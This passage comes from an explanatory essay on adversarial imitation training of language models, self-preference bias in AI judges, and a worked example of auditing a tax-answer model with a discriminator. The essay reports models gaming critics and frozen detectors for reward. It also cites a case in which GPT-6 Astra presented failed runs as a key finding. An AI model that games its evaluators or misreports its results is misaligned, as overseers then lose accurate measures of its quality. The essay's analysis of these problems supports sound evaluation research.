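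Real discriminators fall short of that ideal, and they usually find differences of style first. Once the model has copied the expert's style, the discriminator has to rely on other differences, which may be much harder to find. Training could then stall with a model that writes like the expert but is wrong far more often.

The discriminator probably has to be about as able as the model, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a journalist quotes from real interviews and a model invents its quotations. A discriminator that sees only the finished articles may have no way to tell which quotations are real. A record of how the model produced its article would show that the quotations were invented, but the journalist has no such record, so including it would reveal which article the model wrote. A supervisor who judges the model directly can use the record because they don't have to guess who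 wrote the article.

Imitation can also teach a weaker model the wrong method. An expert may write a proof in four lines because the missing steps are obvious to them. A model that skips the same steps may make mistakes. It would do better to write them all out, but the discriminator would penalise this because the expert never does it.

Finally, no expert examples exist for tasks beyond human skill. Developers could get better examples by giving experts more time or help from other AI systems, but AI help can introduce errors that the experts don't notice. The model would then learn to reproduce those errors.

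### Early failures

Adversarial training first succeeded with images, in the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that researchers introduced in 2014. Text was much harder because a generator can't change a word slightly to improve the discriminator's score, as it can with a pixel. It has to try whole sequences and learn from their scores.

Many papers nevertheless reported that GANs wrote better text than models with ordinary likelihood training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that these comparisons ignored variety. An ordinary model could beat the GANs on quality alone if its temperature was lowered. When quality and variety were compared together across a range of temperatures, the ordinary models were better throughout. They also needed less computation and were easier to train.

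*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which narrowed the gap. ScratchGAN's text was slightly more consistent overall than a likelihood-trained model's but less consistent from phrase to phrase, and it appeared less varied on one measure.

### Adversarial training of current language models

Newer methods start from a language model that already writes well, so it has much less to learn from the discriminator. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used one language model both to answer questions and to act as the discriminator, which they call a critic. The critic receives an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. It doesn't receive the reasoning behind the model's answer, so the model can use as many steps as it needs without penalty.

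The researchers tested the method, RARO, on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the "expert" answers came from GPT-5. The mathematics problems came with correct final answers, but the researchers left out the worked solutions. The poems came from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit them.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
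|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the human original, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | no verifier exists |

The verifier is a program that checks each answer. RARO came close to it on Countdown but stayed about nine points behind on mathematics.

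One result suggests that the critic, which learned from authorship labels, had also learned something about correctness. For each mathematics problem, the smallest model wrote 16 answers, and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. Every answer came from the same model, so recognising the source could not explain the gain.

The mathematics task was unusually favourable, though. The expert answers had no worked solutions, so there was little style to learn, and the most useful remaining difference was whether the answer was right. The training data also contained the correct answer to every problem, which is what a verifier would use. The critic wasn't given a label for the correct answer, but it could detect when the two answers agreed. Essays and legal opinions contain far more stylistic clues and have no answer key.

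The experiment also supports two of the objections to adversarial imitation. When the critic did not reason, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics was only 35.9%, no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, which stopped recognising old tricks as it learned to recognise new ones. Cai and colleagues had to keep showing the critic earlier answers, and on poetry the rewards still oscillated during training.

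In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model, GPT-5-Chat, as the expert and trained five small models to imitate its answers to 200,000 prompts from real users. Their discriminator compares two answers to the same prompt, and its optimal score is again log(p/q), apart from a constant for each prompt. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers.

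GPT-4o scored the results. On new prompts from the same collection, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training. On three other sets of prompts, its averages were 49.5, 49.1 and 51.0, in the same order. Human raters compared three of the adversarially trained models with the originals and the fine-tuned versions. In almost every comparison, they preferred the adversarial model more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

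The human ratings are better evidence because GPT-4o's scores barely distinguish the models. GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, scored 51.7 on the first set, less than two points above the untrained student and slightly below the trained one. Either the trained student, with 14 billion parameters, had become better than its teacher, or GPT-4o failed to detect much of what makes the teacher better.

The gain may also be largely stylistic. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the adversarial student did, but scored lower. Chi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training better captures the teacher's overall style. Neither GPT-4o's scores nor the raters' preferences show whether the answers contained fewer errors.

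### Rewarding a fixed detector's verdict

Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator, froze it, and rewarded a student model for scoring high on it. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen setup is close to using an existing detector as a reward, which developers might try in order to teach a model to write text that scores as human.

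The frozen discriminator had learned to tell the teacher's answers from those the student was producing at the time. Its training included none of the overlong answers that the student produced later, so it might not score them correctly. A machine-text detector has the same weakness. In the sampling experiments, Binoculars rated very surprising text as human even when much of it was nonsense, so a model could get a high reward from it by writing badly.

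A discriminator that keeps learning can adapt to each new trick, but it doesn't measure quality. To measure quality, developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that score answers or choose the better of two.

### Do AI judges favour their own writing?

An AI judge might prefer its own model's answers because it recognises them or because they sound familiar. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found a correlation between how well models recognised their own news summaries and how strongly they preferred them. Another 2024 study, by Wataoka and colleagues, attributed the preference to familiarity, since judges favoured text with lower perplexity. If Wataoka and colleagues are right, a judge could also favour another model's answer because it sounds familiar, without recognising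 which model wrote it.

Some of a judge's preference for its own answers is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's answer is worse than the alternative and count how often the judge still prefers it. Roytburg and colleagues pointed out that this isn't enough, because a judge tends to write a bad answer when the question is hard for it, and it may then also be unable to tell which answer is better.

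The control replaces a bad answer the judge wrote with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, its mistakes don't depend on who wrote the answer. The table shows the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on open-ended requests, where a panel of three other AI models decided which answers were worse. The middle column is the first minus the third.

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (percentage points) |
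|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges chose almost at random, so they often picked their own bad answers, but no more often than they picked other bad answers. Larger judges made both mistakes less often, but improved more slowly on their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter judge was more than twice as likely to choose a bad answer if it had written that answer itself.

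Across 16 models and nine data sets, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and that about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The average may understate the problem for a good judge, because it includes many weak judges whose apparent bias vanished completely. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show whether the difference keeps growing in current models.

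The remaining difference could still arise without judges recognising their own work. Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1848 when the right year is 1846. As a judge, it will approve 1848 from any model but reject another wrong answer, such as 1851. To separate shared mistakes from a preference for its own writing, researchers would need answers from other models that make the same mistake. Both are harmful for oversight because the judge approves the errors that the model is prone to make.

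*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that flawed measurement may explain much of the reported preference, while the cause of the rest is still contested.

A model may also fail to notice what is wrong with its own work, and is then unlikely to mark itself down for it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had leading models attempt tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

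Current models' work still has faults for a judge to find. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round of tests, none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How a hidden signature changes an evaluation

An AI judge's small preference for predictable text can change the result of an evaluation even if no single verdict looks wrong. Suppose a developer compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, and expert readers would find them equally good overall. In 600 pairs, one answer is clearly better and the judge chooses it, giving each model 300 wins. The other 400 pairs are too close to call, and in these the judge chooses the more predictable answer, which is A's in 300 of them. A therefore wins by 600 to 400.

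A now wins 60% of the comparisons. A supervisor who reviewed the verdicts one at a time would find each defensible, because either choice is reasonable in a close pair. The bias shows up only when people judge the close pairs themselves and split them about evenly. If the developer used these verdicts as rewards, training could turn a slight preference into a dominant habit, as in the example of the ten phrasings.

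Choosing a judge from another company helps only if its preferences are different. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether judges favour other models from their own family, using judges that never score their own output. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave as they do. Family names are an imperfect guide to similar behaviour, since some models from other companies write much like Claude.

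Adding more judges or reversing the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. In that study, AI judges' ratings of an answer's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This may be because people don't count a long answer as verbose if it needs the space. Averaging the ratings of many such AI judges would make the scores very consistent, but they would still largely reflect length.

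A better control is to compare answers of equal quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) does this automatically, using a baseline that excludes the judge's own answers. Its quality scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. But AI judges decide which answers are equally good, so the method can miss a flaw that none of them detects. Experts still need to check a random sample, with enough time and access to sources.

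### An audit with a discriminator

Discriminators can also help experts decide what to check. Suppose a firm wants a model to answer tax questions. It has 2,000 questions, each with one answer from a human adviser and one from the model. The numbers in this example are invented.

The firm trains a discriminator on the questions and answers for 1,500 of the cases and tests it on the other 500. The AUC is 0.98, which shows only that the two sources differ. The firm then removes differences in layout, punctuation and spacing, trains a new discriminator, and gets an AUC of 0.95.

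To remove differences of style, the firm has a second language model turn every answer into a plain list of conclusions, reasons and warnings. This includes the advisers' answers, because rewriting only the first model's answers would reveal their source. A discriminator trained on these lists has an AUC of 0.71.

Different advisers also give different advice, so the firm needs to know how much separation is normal. It repeats the procedure with answers from two groups of advisers and gets an AUC of 0.58. The model's answers therefore differ in content from the advisers' answers more than the two groups' answers differ from each other.

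Next, the firm asks experts to look for serious omissions in three sets of answers, mixed together and unlabelled. The experts see the original answers because the rewriting may have added or removed a mistake.

| Answers | Number checked | Serious omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers with the most model-like scores | 100 | 24 |
| Random sample of the other 400 model answers | 100 | 8 |
| Random sample of the advisers' answers | 100 | 8 |

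The gap between 24 and 8 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the second sample is representative, about 56 of the model's 500 answers have a serious omission. The 100 answers that the discriminator ranked highest include 24 of these, or 43%, while a random 100 would be expected to include about 11. But more than half of the answers with serious omissions have lower scores, so the firm can't safely leave the lower-scored answers unread.

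The experts notice that most of the 24 answers never ask whether the client has lived abroad. To test whether the discriminator was responding to this, the firm adds the missing question to one copy of those answers and an irrelevant question of the same length to another. If only the missing question makes the discriminator score the answers as more like an adviser's, the omission is probably part of what it detected. If both questions have the same effect, it was probably responding to something else, such as the number of questions. The high-scoring answers might also just concern harder cases, which the firm can check by comparing answers on the same tax topic.

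If the experts had instead found eight omissions in each of the three sets, the remaining separation would have had no visible connection with omissions. It might have reflected something harmless, such as which of two equally relevant rules the model mentions first.

If the AUC had fallen to 0.5 after the rewriting, the firm would still need to check whether its discriminator could have found a defect. It could plant one, for example by changing a tax threshold in a fifth of the advisers' answers, and train a discriminator to separate the altered set from untouched answers by other advisers. If that discriminator also failed, the AUC of 0.5 would be no evidence of whether the model gets its thresholds right.
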